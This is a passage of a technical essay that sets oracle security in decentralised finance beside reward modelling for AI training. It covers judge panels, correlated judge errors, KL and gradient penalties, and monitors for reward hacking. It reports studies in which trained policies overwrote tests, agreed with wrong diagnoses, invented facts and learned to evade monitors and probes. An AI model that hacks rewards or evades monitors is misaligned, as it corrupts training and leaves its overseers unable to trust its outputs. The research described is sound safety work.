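The case for a panel of AI judges starts from similar arithmetic. Suppose each of three judges gives the wrong verdict on 10% of answers. If their errors are independent, a majority is wrong when exactly two err or all three do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If three judges each err on 10% of answers and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong on 2.8% of answers. If the judges always err on the same answers, the vote is wrong on 10%. If half of each judge's errors come from a flaw all three share and the rest are independent, the vote is wrong on about 5.8%, and adding more judges with the same flaw can never bring that below 5%.

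Finance has long had the same problem with combined opinions. Zbandut and Goldstein (2026), in *Vault as a credit instrument*, cite a study of 4,399 corporate bonds on which rating agencies disagreed. Averaging two ratings gave a typical forecast error of 56.8 hundredths of a percentage point, against 62 to 63 for using a single agency or always taking the more cautious rating. They also cite research on company defaults in which models that ignored a hidden factor common to all the companies underestimated extreme losses about tenfold. Zbandut and Goldstein therefore average their own risk measures in normal conditions, but let the weakest one dominate where a single failure could invalidate them all.

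When a policy trains against a panel, the average error rate matters less than how often the panel accepts one particular type of bad answer. Suppose each judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 60% of a certain type of bad one, and their errors are independent:

| Rule for accepting an answer | Correct answers accepted | Bad answers of this type accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One judge accepts | 90% | 60% |
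| At least two of three accept | 97% | 65% |
| All three accept | 73% | 22% |

Majority voting makes this flaw worse, because voting strengthens whatever most judges already tend to do. Requiring all three to agree cuts the false-positive rate by almost two thirds, but the panel then rejects more than a quarter of correct answers. That trade-off may be worthwhile, since Egashira and colleagues found that rejecting correct answers did less harm in training than some patterns of false acceptance. But if the three judges share the flaw completely, all three rules accept 60% of the bad answers.

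### What ensembles of reward models achieved

Early experiments with several reward models were encouraging. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) built on the method of Gao and colleagues, using a large reward model to stand in for the true reward. They trained several smaller models and combined their scores in three ways, taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. When the policy picked its best-scoring answer from many, the last two rules almost eliminated the fall in true reward caused by over-optimisation. With reinforcement learning, these rules reduced the fall, and combining them with a small penalty for moving away from the starting policy prevented it.

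Under the lowest-score rule, an answer that one model overrates gains nothing unless every other model overrates it too. A mean is more vulnerable because reward models' scores usually have no fixed upper limit, so one extreme score can outweigh several sensible ones. In the same way, one manipulated pool can outweigh several unmanipulated ones.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) examines how different the reward models in an ensemble need to be. In some ensembles, the models shared the same pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, and differed only in the random choices made during later training on preferences. In others, the models differed from pretraining onwards. Both kinds of ensemble did better than a single reward model, and those with separate pretraining did best. Neither kind eliminated reward hacking, because the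 policy exploited errors that all the models in an ensemble shared.

Reward models that were pretrained separately can still share errors, because they may have learned from similar text and from people with similar preferences. If human raters favour confident answers, reward models trained on their choices are likely to favour confident answers too. Combining such models reduces the accidental errors of each one, but not the errors they all learned from the raters.

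### How often judges make the same mistake

Newer general models also share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as they become more capable, and that judges favour models similar to themselves. A developer who replaces three mediocre judges with three excellent ones may therefore get fewer errors, but the judges may have a larger share of those errors in common.

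*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) allows a rough check on judges that were looking for reward hacking. Seven AI agents worked on small prediction tasks with a planted shortcut that raised the score on a public test but not on a hidden one. Two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then judged whether each agent's final solution was a reward hack, and they agreed on 93.6% of 1,258 runs.

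The judges agreed on 96.7% and 97.6% of runs on the two tasks with a real pattern to learn, but on only 86.4% on the third. That task used random labels, so any success beyond luck on the public test had to come from fitting those particular labels. Claude found hacking in 11.7% of the runs on this task and GPT-5.4 in 21.0%, and two judges giving verdicts at random at those rates would have agreed 72% of the time. Prasad and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the judges differing on how much luck could explain a good score.

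The researchers also compared the judges with people's verdicts on a small set of cases deliberately chosen to be difficult. Each judge matched the human verdict in 19 (76%) of the 25 cases where everyone gave a clear answer. In the 23 cases where the two judges agreed with each other, their verdict matched the human one 18 times (78%), only slightly more often than each judge's did alone.

These counts show that the two judges were far from independent. Each disagreed with the human verdict in six cases, and in five of those the other judge did too. Two independent judges with the same success rate would be expected to disagree with it together in only one or two of 25 cases. The second judge therefore added almost nothing in the cases where a second opinion would be most useful. The sample is small, and the cases were not random, so they are not a reliable guide to the judges' accuracy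 on the other runs. The human verdicts may also have been wrong in some cases.

Prasad and colleagues then had a third model, GLM-5.2, judge every run. Its developer had made none of the tested agents. It agreed with GPT-5.4 on 96.4% of runs and with Claude on 93.5%. They also checked whether Claude and GPT-5.4 were lenient towards agents from their own families, and found no significant effect. These results make favouritism a less likely explanation for the verdicts, but they don't rule out shared mistakes. All the judges saw the same evidence, including each solution's score on the hidden test, so some of their agreement resembles that of seven price services reading one exchange. A judge used in training would rarely have such revealing evidence.

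The rate at which judges disagree also gives only a lower limit on their error. When two judges disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong, so two judges who disagree on 6.4% of cases must have an average error rate of at least 3.2%. The rate could be much higher, because cases where both are wrong count as agreement.

### Asking one judge repeatedly

Developers can also average several scores from the same judge, which reduces the noise but not the bias. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, averaging nine independent scores cuts it to 0.1, and averaging 100 cuts it to 0.03. But if the judge adds 0.2 points for self-praise, the average stays 0.2 points too high however many scores it includes.

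Asking a judge for a yes-or-no verdict several times and taking the majority can make an error either less or more likely. If the judge has a 30% chance of accepting a particular bad answer on each attempt, the majority of nine attempts will accept it only about 10% of the time. If the chance is 60%, the majority will accept it about 73% of the time. Repetition has no effect if a 30% false-positive rate means that the judge always accepts bad answers to three problems in ten and always rejects bad answers to the other seven.

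Removing noise can still be worthwhile, since noisy rewards slow learning. But with less noise, a policy will also learn to exploit a bias faster.

Time-weighted averages stop being a useful model for AI judges here. A trader has to pay to keep a price false for 150 blocks, but a policy does no extra work when developers show the judge the same bad answer 150 times.

### Choosing judges and handling disagreement

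Since similar judges add little, developers should choose panel members that make different errors. They can test for this by giving the whole panel the known types of bad answer and counting how often all its members accept the same one. Accuracy on ordinary answers doesn't measure this overlap. Among the judges Lyu and colleagues tested, one accepted each of their 14 types of worthless answer on at most 0.4% of problems. If that judge could veto acceptances in a panel of three, the panel's false-positive rate for those types could not exceed 0.4%, even if the other two judges shared every flaw. Under majority voting, those two could outvote it.

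Disagreement is also easier to handle in training than in lending. If a lending protocol rejects conflicting prices, its users may be unable to borrow or close a loan until the oracle recovers. A training run can leave out an answer on which the judges disagree and continue with the others. At BAITBENCH's disagreement rate, that would remove about one verdict in sixteen. However, the removed cases would come disproportionately from the hardest tasks, so the model would get less training where it may need it most. In the hard sample, leaving out disagreements would have removed only one of each judge's six errors.

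## Do limits, pauses and monitors contain the damage?

Medians and panels make a false report less likely, while caps, price bounds and pauses limit the damage when one gets through. In training, developers can limit how far a policy moves from its starting point, or add a monitor that looks for reward hacking.

### Capping the loss

Nostra's attacker borrowed about $3.5 million against almost worthless NSTR tokens. If Nostra had capped total loans against NSTR at $50,000, the attacker could have taken at most that amount, whether the oracle overstated the price 8,306-fold or a million-fold.

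The limit has to cover all borrowers together, because one person can open many accounts. It also has to apply to the amount lent. A limit on the number of tokens deposited, like Moonwell's, still allows larger loans as the reported price rises.

A cap can also make manipulation unprofitable if designers base it on how much money the market holds. Take the earlier pool of 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 USDC, and a protocol that uses its price and lends 80% of the reported value. If an attacker multiplies the price by *m* and borrows up to a cap *B*, then

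profit = *B* × (1 − 1 ÷ 0.8*m*) − cost of moving the price

The part in brackets is the share of the loan that the abandoned collateral doesn't cover. Without a cap, quadrupling the price earned the attacker $1.2 million, even after other traders had taken their full profit from the distortion. With a cap of $1 million, the attacker does best by nearly doubling the price, which earns about $134,000. If the cap is below about $495,000, no distortion is profitable.

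That break-even cap is roughly a quarter of the pool's USDC balance, so if half the money leaves the pool, the cap has to halve. The calculation holds only if the attacker bears the full cost of moving the price. If the protocol reads the price within a single transaction, the attacker pays little more than fees, and the cap limits the loss without deterring the attack.

Caps turn away honest borrowers, so protocols have a commercial reason to set them high. The Defiant's *pendle oracle move liquidates usd36 million* describes liquidations in a Morpho market in August 2026. Eight days earlier, a forum user had pointed out that the market showed 55.9 million borrowed against 7.3 million liquid.

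### How much error a protocol can tolerate

A lending protocol already has some protection against wrong prices, because it lends less than the collateral is worth. *Analysis of DeFi Oracles*, a Bank of Canada paper (Deng, Beillahi and colleagues, 2024), presents a tool called OVer that calculates how much error this margin can absorb.

OVer reads a protocol's source code and finds the checks that depend on an oracle's price. It replaces each loop that adds up a borrower's assets with a single sum. It writes every check twice, once with the reported prices and once with the true ones. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions, then looks for the largest price error at which any loan that passes the first version must also pass the second.

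The worst case is that the oracle overstates the collateral and understates the borrowed asset. If both prices can be wrong by a fraction δ, a protocol that means to lend a share *c* of the collateral's value actually lends up to

*c* × (1 + δ) ÷ (1 − δ)

For Compound, with *c* at 70% and errors of 10%, this comes to 86%, so the intended margin of 30% shrinks to 14%. The margin disappears when δ reaches (1 − *c*) ÷ (1 + *c*). That formula closely matches OVer's results for the main lending protocols:

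| Protocol | Debt allowed as a share of collateral | Largest tolerable error |
|---|---|---|
| Warp | 67% | 20% |
| Compound | 70% | 17% |
| Morpho | 83% | 9% |
| Aave | 85% | 8% |
| dForce | 85% | 8% |

The ten benchmarks also included Euler, which could tolerate a 9% price error, xToken, which could tolerate 2%, and Solo and Beefy, which could tolerate none. The tenth was a fictional protocol that tolerated 42%, since only one of its prices could be wrong. OVer extracted the checks from each protocol in under ten seconds, but the solver sometimes ran out of time when a borrower could hold more than one asset of each kind.

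Deng and colleagues compared these limits with price records from ETH's most volatile days between June 2020 and September 2022. Chainlink's price moved by up to 13.9% within about half an hour, and Uniswap's by up to 42.5% between two updates. They conclude that most of the protocols were unsafe at times.

This is probably too pessimistic for the protocols that used Chainlink. The paper treats the whole move between two updates as the error, even though it assumes the true price lay between them. If it lay halfway, Chainlink's worst error was about 7%, which Aave and dForce could barely tolerate. Uniswap's was about 21%, which was still too much for Warp or Euler.

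Delaying prices, a common precaution, can make price errors larger. The lending protocol MakerDAO uses prices that are an hour old, which gives people time to notice a false one. When Deng and colleagues applied the same delay to Chainlink's data, it reduced one deviation from 12.6% to 7.8%. In another period, it raised the largest deviation from 3.3% to 15.3%, which was too large for five of the ten benchmarks to tolerate.

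### A price limit that caused liquidations

Aave limits how fast the reported price of some tokens can rise. One of them is wstETH, which represents ETH that its owners have deposited to help run Ethereum. It slowly gains value against ETH as rewards build up, so a sudden jump in its exchange rate probably means manipulation. Aave stores an exchange rate and a date, works out the most the rate could have grown since then, and ignores anything above that.

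In March 2026 this limit fell nearly 3% below the true rate. The *Post-Mortem* by Chaos Labs, which ran the oracle, explains that nobody had updated the stored rate for over a year. The rate needed to rise by 6.1%, but another safeguard allowed only 3% in one update. The system raised the rate by 3% but stored the date that belonged to the full increase, which made the limit too low.

Borrowers close to their limits could suddenly be liquidated. The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026) reports that 34 accounts lost about 10,938 wstETH. Nobody had manipulated a price. Aave recovered 141.5 ETH of the liquidators' bonuses for the affected users and planned to cover the rest from its treasury.

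One forum user suggested automatically pausing liquidations whenever the limit fell unusually low. Chaos Labs replied that this could disable the protection against manipulation, because the limit has to be able to sit below the market rate to reject an inflated price, and that would trigger the pause. The firm instead planned to check each update beforehand and reject any that would put the limit below the current rate plus some room for growth. That seems the better fix, since it catches a mistaken limit before it affects a loan.

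### Vesu, September 2026

Vesu, a lending protocol on Starknet, had a similar problem on 4 September 2026. Its oracle, Pragma, briefly supplied wrong prices, and liquidators closed 47 borrowing positions, affecting about $3 million of collateral. Whale Alert's *Vesu says faulty Pragma oracle caused $3 million in abnormal liquidations* (2026) reports Vesu's statement that its contracts had worked as intended. The contracts had applied their liquidation rules to the wrong prices.

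Vesu's newer version can reject some bad prices. ChainSecurity's *VESU VesuV2 Audit* lists a timeout, a number of sources and a time window among the settings for each asset. Another security firm, OpenZeppelin (2025), describes the price as a median of several sources and says the number of providers and the age of the data can also be checked. These measures help when a feed stops updating or loses sources, but not when a wrong price is recent and comes from enough sources.

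A cap on borrowing wouldn't have helped these borrowers either, because it protects lenders when a price overstates the value of collateral. Borrowers need protection when a price understates their collateral or overstates their debt. A protocol can require a second source to confirm a large price move before anyone may liquidate, or it can pause liquidations altogether.

### What an automatic pause costs

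Xiong, Liu and Li (2026), in *A Lifecycle-Oriented Detection and Defense Framework for Price Manipulation Attacks in DeFi*, tested an automatic pause in a simulated pool of 100 ETH and 200,000 USDC. Selling 50 ETH into the pool cut the price of ETH there from 2,000 USDC to 889, a fall of 55.56%. An oracle that used the pool's current price would have reported this lower figure. The protected oracle used a time-weighted average, which stayed within 5% of the original price. It also stopped supplying prices once the market price differed from the average by more than 10%.

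The simulation covers one attack and no genuine market crashes, which would trigger the same pause. If the market price falls from $15 to $11 in the earlier example of a $100 loan against 10 tokens, the market price and the 30-minute average stay more than 10% apart for about 21 minutes. The loan qualifies for liquidation at $11, but the pause prevents it. If the price falls below $10 during the pause, the collateral no longer covers the debt.

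Pausing new loans is much safer than pausing liquidations. If the alarm is false, some people have to wait to borrow, but existing loans are no riskier. Moonwell cut its borrowing limits within minutes of its February 2026 pricing error, but that didn't stop liquidators from seizing collateral from sound borrowers. Pausing liquidations would have left lenders exposed to any loans that really were failing. A protocol therefore needs separate controls for new loans and liquidations, with stricter conditions for pausing liquidations.

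### Finding the missing checks

Xiong and colleagues also built a tool that looks for missing safeguards before a protocol goes live. They use an existing model of an oracle's life cycle, which has five stages:

- **Creation:** The oracle collects raw prices.
- **Submission:** Nodes send their observations to the blockchain.
- **Consensus:** A contract combines the observations.
- **Election:** The network chooses which nodes may report.
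- **Elimination:** The network removes nodes and handles changes of identity.

They consider election the best stage to attack, because whoever controls the reporting nodes controls the price. But the two attacks they examine in detail exploited weaknesses in how contracts used prices. At Twindex, which lost about $3.8 million in 2022, anyone could trigger a price update, and the contract accepted prices more than 50% outside the normal range.

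The tool treats every price entering a contract as suspect and traces it through the code. It warns if the price can be used in a loan or liquidation decision without passing checks on, for example, its age, its deviation from earlier prices or the amount of money in the pool it came from.

Xiong and colleagues tested this on 160 contracts, 52 of them vulnerable. Their reported rates correspond to finding 48 of the vulnerable contracts and wrongly flagging 5 of the other 108, an accuracy of 94.38%. They also call this figure precision, but precision is the share of warnings that are correct, which is about 91% on these counts. Precision would be lower where vulnerable contracts are less common. If one contract in twenty were vulnerable, about half of the warnings would be false.

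The tool can find a missing limit, but it can't tell whether an existing one is set correctly. Aave's contract had a limit on price growth, but the numbers stored in it caused the trouble.

### Keeping a policy near its starting point

Aave's limit ties a price to an earlier one. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty does something similar in training, by making it costly for a policy to move away from its starting version. Training then maximises

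average score − β × KL(π, π₀)

KL(π, π₀) = Σ π(*y*) × log(π(*y*) ÷ π₀(*y*))

Here π(*y*) is the probability that the current policy gives answer *y*, and π₀(*y*) is the probability that the starting policy gives it. The sum over all possible answers is zero if the two policies are identical, and it grows as the current policy favours answers that the starting policy rarely gave. The developers choose β, the strength of the penalty.

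The policy that maximises this objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by *e* to the power of (score ÷ β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a type of bad answer starts at 1% of all answers to a problem, and the judge always scores it 1 and everything else 0. With β at 0.5, training raises it to about 7%. With β at 0.2 it reaches 60%, and with β at 0.1 more than 99%.

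These percentages would be the same for a correct method that the starting policy uses 1% of the time. A KL penalty therefore works best when the starting policy already answers well, and it hinders training most when the policy has a lot to learn.

A starting point can also go out of date, as Aave's stored rate did. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested a method that regularly replaces the reference policy with the current one. They trained models to summarise online posts and used a larger reward model to compare the results with reference summaries. For one model with a billion parameters, the win rate rose from 62.2% with a fixed reference policy to 78.1% with resets. For the strongest of the four models, resets made almost no difference. Each reset also removes some protection,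 because any bad habit the policy has already learned becomes part of the new reference policy.

### Gradient regularisation

Ackermann and colleagues propose a different limit, which doesn't depend on where the policy started. They argue that a slight change to the policy would often lose a hacked reward, for example when a judge accepts a wrong answer only because of its particular formatting. A good answer's score should survive small changes, so training should favour policies whose scores don't depend on details like formatting.

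The gradient of the average score shows how fast it changes as the model's weights change. Gradient regularisation penalises its squared length:

average score − γ × ‖gradient‖²

Here γ sets the strength of the penalty. To apply the penalty, the training program calculates the gradient, moves the weights slightly in that direction and calculates the gradient again. It then uses the difference between the two gradients to adjust the weights so that the gradient gets smaller. In one experiment, this raised the time for one update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating the answers.

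Ackermann and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that flatter peaks go with more accurate rewards. It assumes that answers vary continuously and that similar answers deserve similar rewards. Neither assumption fits arithmetic very well, because changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the mathematical argument.

The main test with an AI judge trained two small policies on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The judge was a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that saw the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. The table shows how many test problems the policies actually solved. For comparison, the last two columns show results from training with an exact program in place of the judge.

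| Training method | AI judge, 0.5B policy | AI judge, 1.5B policy | Exact checker, 0.5B policy | Exact checker, 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 20.7% | 1.9% | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% | 44.2% | 72.4% |
| Gradient regularisation | 41.0% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 75.7% |

Without a penalty, the larger policy learned to get high scores from the judge with odd formatting and almost stopped solving problems. Both penalties prevented this, and gradient regularisation did so with less loss of accuracy. The exact checker still gave better results than the judge under every method, so neither penalty makes up for a weak judge.

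The third column shows that a limit can lower accuracy when the reward is sound. The KL penalty lowered the small policy's accuracy by about eight points, while gradient regularisation raised it. The smaller policy's results are averages of three runs, but the larger policy's come from single runs, so its exact gaps are less certain.

The gradient's length also rose when reward hacking began, so it might serve as an alarm. However, Ackermann and colleagues warn that a judge may have flat regions where it gives high scores to wrong answers. The penalty could push a policy towards these regions, and the falling gradient would be falsely reassuring. The researchers didn't observe this, but under GRPO the gradient also disappears once a judge accepts every answer in a group, so a policy that always fools its judge could look stable.

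### Stopping early and discounting uncertain scores

Developers can also stop training before the policy gets worse, if they track its quality with something better than the judge's own scores, but there may be no single best moment to stop. Ackermann and colleagues trained a policy on harder mathematics with an exact checker and no penalty, and grouped the test questions by how well the model did on them at the start. Accuracy on the hardest group rose from 11.7% to 15.2% by step 250, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000. Over the same steps, accuracy on the easiest group rose from 83.0% to 87.0%, then to 87.9%. Stopping at step 250 would therefore have left accuracy 0.9 points higher on the hardest group and 0.9 points lower on the easiest than stopping at step 1,000, a trade-off that a single overall average could have hidden.

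Another option is to trust a score less when judges disagree about it. The ensembles of Coste and colleagues included a rule of this kind, which lowers an answer's average score in proportion to the spread:

adjusted score = average − λ × variance

Suppose three judges score one answer 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and all three score another 0.6. The first answer has the higher average, 0.7, but its variance is 0.08. With λ at 2, its adjusted score falls to 0.54 and the second answer wins. As with any panel, this rule misses errors that the judges share. It also penalises unusual but correct solutions that only some judges score highly.

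### Monitors that look for reward hacking

A monitor checks answers for signs of reward hacking, separately from the judge or program that scores them. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested how well monitors work when training responds to their verdicts. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on three tasks with known loopholes. The model could pass coding problems by overwriting the tests, please patients by agreeing with a wrong diagnosis, or make biographies look more detailed by inventing facts. It found all three loopholes without special prompts or planted examples. Each experiment had ten runs, all with a KL penalty.

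The monitors were either language models that read the answers or probes, which are small classifiers that read the policy's internal activity. The researchers either penalised flagged answers or "screened" them by removing them from training.

With simple penalties on the coding task, most runs still ended in reward hacking, and the policies solved far fewer problems than one trained without the loophole. Wong and colleagues then made artificial monitors by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. Those with 70% and 90% accuracy did at least as well as real monitors whose accuracy before training was equal or higher. As with noisy judges, the policy could not learn to trigger random mistakes.

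Whether hacking pays depends on how often the monitor catches it. A solution earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for running, and the penalty was 3 points. Around the time hacking took off, honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time, the average rewards are

hacking: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

honest attempt: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

At 70% accuracy, the same calculation gives 1.4 for hacking and 0.65 for an honest attempt. The two are equal at about 82%. A policy that learns to evade the monitor can therefore make hacking the better option again, even if the penalty stays the same.

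### What happens when the verdict becomes part of the reward

Wong and colleagues found that policies learned to evade both kinds of monitor. When the monitor was a language model, hacked answers more often included text that made them look legitimate. The share of hacked answers with an explanation after the code rose from 5% without a monitor to 29% with one. When the monitor was a probe, the policy first exploited errors the probe already made. Later, the policy's internal activity changed in ways that lowered the probe's score. An ordinary penalty was enough to cause this change, even though training never gave the policy direct access to the probe.

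Some of this evasion also worked on monitors that played no part in training. In three runs, the accuracy of the language model used in training dropped by 43%, and that of three other language models dropped by 30% to 34% on the same answers. Keeping a spare monitor out of training therefore gives only partial protection.

Runs with stronger penalties hacked less often, but their internal activity shifted more to evade the probe monitoring them. Wong and colleagues measured a penalty's strength by dividing its average size by the average size of the other rewards during the first 20 steps. With the strongest penalty, which also grew with the probe's score, 40% of runs collapsed into giving only incorrect answers.

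Screening gives the policy less to learn from, because a flagged answer earns neither a reward nor a penalty. It completely prevented the change in internal activity that probes had caused, but policies could still exploit the probe's existing mistakes. Screening did not help when the monitors were language models.

More capable monitors worked better. All four language models used as monitors did about equally well on a test before training, but policies trained with GLM 5.1 as the monitor solved 19.4% of the coding problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B. Easier training problems also reduced hacking. Without a monitor, all the runs on hard problems ended in hacking, compared with 60% of those on easy ones, which fits what Lyu and colleagues found with AI judges.

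Wong and colleagues then combined several of these changes on the other two tasks. They lowered the threshold for flagging an answer, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, and used either a stronger language model or a probe with screening. In the medical task, both combinations reduced agreement with wrong diagnoses to about the level of a model trained without the loophole. The probe version lowered performance by 1.2 points, while the language-model version did not lower it.

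In the biography task, the stronger language model cut hacking by 86.2 points, but the probe cut it by only 9. The probe caught 68% of the bad answers in its own training data but only about 30% of those that appeared during the run.

With the lower threshold, the monitor also flags more honest answers. If flagged answers are penalised, training discourages these honest ones, and if they are screened out, the policy learns nothing from them. The researchers could measure that loss because they knew each loophole and had correct labels. Developers who don't know what their model will exploit would have to choose the threshold without that information.

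## Can disputes and appeals correct a wrong verdict?

A monitor that reads every answer can't check each one carefully, so it makes mistakes. An optimistic oracle carefully checks only the answers that someone disputes. This works only if someone who knows the right answer can profit from disputing a wrong one, and whoever settles the dispute would lose more than they gain by lying.

### From proposal to final vote

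The optimistic oracle run by UMA settles bets on Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade shares in possible answers to a question. A share in the winning answer pays out a dollar and the others pay nothing. UMA's documentation describes the process:

1. Someone posts a question with instructions for answering it, a reward, the size of the bond and the length of the challenge period.
2. A proposer submits an answer and deposits the bond.
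3. Anyone may dispute the answer during the challenge period by depositing a bond too. If nobody does, the oracle accepts the answer, returns the bond and pays the reward.
4. A dispute goes to people who have staked (locked up) UMA's own token. They vote secretly for 24 hours and reveal their votes over the next 24. An answer needs 65% of the staked tokens to win.
5. Whoever was wrong forfeits their bond. A successful disputer receives part of the proposer's. Token holders who voted against the majority, or didn't vote, lose some of their stake to those who voted with it.

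UMA says 99.8% of requests are settled without a vote, while *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports that about 1.5% of proposals are disputed. Either way, votes are rare, which keeps the oracle cheap to run. Most disputes are also mundane. In *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) counted 3,323 votes before June 2026, and 54% ended in a ruling that the proposer had answered too early.

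### When a dispute pays

Suppose a disputer risks $500 and wins $250 if the vote agrees. With *p* as the chance of winning, disputing pays on average only if

250 × *p* > 500 × (1 − *p*), which means *p* > 2/3

A trader who thinks a proposal is 60% likely to be wrong would lose $50 on average by disputing it. If nobody is more confident than that, the oracle accepts an answer that is probably false. A smaller bond would encourage these disputes but also frivolous ones, and each requires a vote.

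The calculation leaves out the cost of looking for errors. If one proposal in a hundred is wrong and each takes $3 of someone's time to check, a checker spends an average of $300 to find one error and earn $250. Checking therefore pays less as proposers become more honest, and if people stop checking, lying becomes profitable again. Polymarket has some protection against this, because traders who would lose money from a false answer have a reason to check it whatever the bond pays.

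### Raising the stakes

Augur, an older prediction market, lets the two sides of a dispute keep outbidding each other. Peterson, Krug and colleagues (2015), in *Augur*, set the bond needed to overturn the current answer at

bond = 2 × (all stake so far) − 3 × (stake already on the new answer)

If someone reports "Yes" with a stake of 100 tokens, the dispute can go like this:

| Step | Answer supported | Tokens added | Total on Yes | Total on No |
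|---|---|---|---|---|
| First report | Yes | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| First dispute | No | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Second dispute | Yes | 300 | 400 | 200 |
| Third dispute | No | 600 | 400 | 800 |
| Fourth dispute | Yes | 1,200 | 1,600 | 800 |

After every dispute, the leading side has staked twice as much as the other. If nobody disputes again, the winners share the losers' stake and make 50%, so here too a disputer needs to be at least two-thirds sure. Several people can pool their tokens to fill one bond, so an honest user doesn't have to match a rich liar alone.

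Each round lasts a week. Once a bond exceeds 2.5% of all Augur's tokens, the token splits into one version for each possible answer. In this example, with a supply of one million tokens, that would happen at the ninth dispute. Holders have up to 60 days to choose a version, and the version that attracts the most tokens decides the bet. Peterson and colleagues expect the false version to become worthless, since nobody would want to bet on a platform whose oracle had reported a false answer.

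Kleros, a blockchain-based court, sends each appeal to a larger panel of randomly drawn jurors. A survey of prediction markets, also titled *SoK*, favours larger panels and higher fees on appeal because they raise the cost of buying a verdict only when a dispute persists.

### What secures the last vote

Escalation has to end somewhere, and the final vote is secure only while corrupting it costs more than it yields. Peterson and colleagues estimate both sides for Augur. They assume that holders of at least 20% of the tokens would choose the true version in a split. An attacker would have to move at least as many tokens to the false version, where they would lose all their value. The most the attacker could gain is all the money in Augur's open bets, plus the money in outside bets that copy Augur's results, which they assume is at most half as much again. The vote is therefore secure if

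0.2 × value of all tokens > 1.5 × money in open bets

The tokens must be worth at least 7.5 times the money in open bets, but nobody can measure the outside bets, so the margin is a guess.

A corrupt majority at UMA would keep its tokens, and the expected penalty is a fall in their price. Voters must wait a week to withdraw their stake, so they cannot sell before the market reacts. If an attacker controls the vote with $60 million of tokens and the price then drops by 20%, the attack costs $12 million, and any false ruling that yields more than that is profitable. Meanwhile, honest voters lose part of their stake for disagreeing with the majority.

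Liu and colleagues compared the money at stake in 3,029 disputed Polymarket questions with the value of the UMA tokens needed to control the vote, and the money at stake was greater in 24 cases. This comparison overstates the danger because an attacker would have to own every losing share to collect the full amount. It also counts the full value of the tokens as the attacker's cost, which understates the danger because the attacker might lose only a fraction of that value. According to *SoK*, 13 wallets held more than 65% of UMA's votes and the top five held 45.6%, so a few people might be enough to form a corrupt majority.

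At least one oracle vote has gone against the public evidence. In March 2025, Polymarket had a question on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April, with about $7 million in trades. As Liu and colleagues recount, someone proposed "Yes" before any agreement existed, others disputed it, and the oracle still settled on "Yes".

One proposal would add a review after the vote. Winners would get their money at once, but the voters' stake would stay locked for a time, and anyone could post a bond to have a higher authority examine the ruling. The authority would not reverse the payout, but it could confiscate the stake of those who voted for a false answer and use it to compensate the people they harmed. With a 65% threshold, a question on which an attacker could make $1 million would need at least $1.54 million of stake behind the vote.

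In their simulation, rewards of about $480 or less per question attracted enough stake for 99% of the questions that could be secured, even with high checking costs. The rewards are low partly because one or a few large holders can often supply all the stake. Those few holders then decide the first verdict, so security depends heavily on the review. Liu and colleagues' proof assumes that someone always requests a review of a false ruling and that the higher authority always rules correctly.

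### The Zelensky suit market

Some questions have no clear right answer for a higher authority to find. On 22 May 2025, Polymarket opened a market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. Ukrainska Pravda's *Zelensky's suit caused a scandal on the Polymarket crypto forecast exchange* reports that the terms required a photograph or video confirmed by reliable sources. In late June, Zelensky attended a NATO summit in a dark tailored jacket that the BBC and others called a suit.

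The first answer was "Yes". According to Bankless, challengers disputed it and proposed "No", and others then disputed that, which sent the question to UMA's token holders. They ruled "No". By then people had bet more than $200 million, according to a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*.

The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports accusations that large UMA holders manipulated the result. Holders can bet on questions they later vote on, so the suspicion is reasonable even without proof. There was also an honest case for "No", because UMA had settled a similar market in May without counting Zelensky's similar outfit as a suit.

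Liu and colleagues class the suit market as ambiguous and exclude such cases from their guarantee. Confiscating stake from people who voted for the wrong answer makes no sense if the question has no single right answer. Better wording would help, but it is hard to foresee every case. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, June 2026) describes a dispute over whether an interim agreement met a requirement for "permanent" peace. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, July 2026) reports a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's way of settling questions is open to manipulation.

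### Settling a price dispute by trading

Prices can be disputed without a vote. A 2025 post on Ethereum's research forum, *Proposal for a trust-minimized price oracle*, describes an oracle in which anyone who reports a price must be willing to trade at it.

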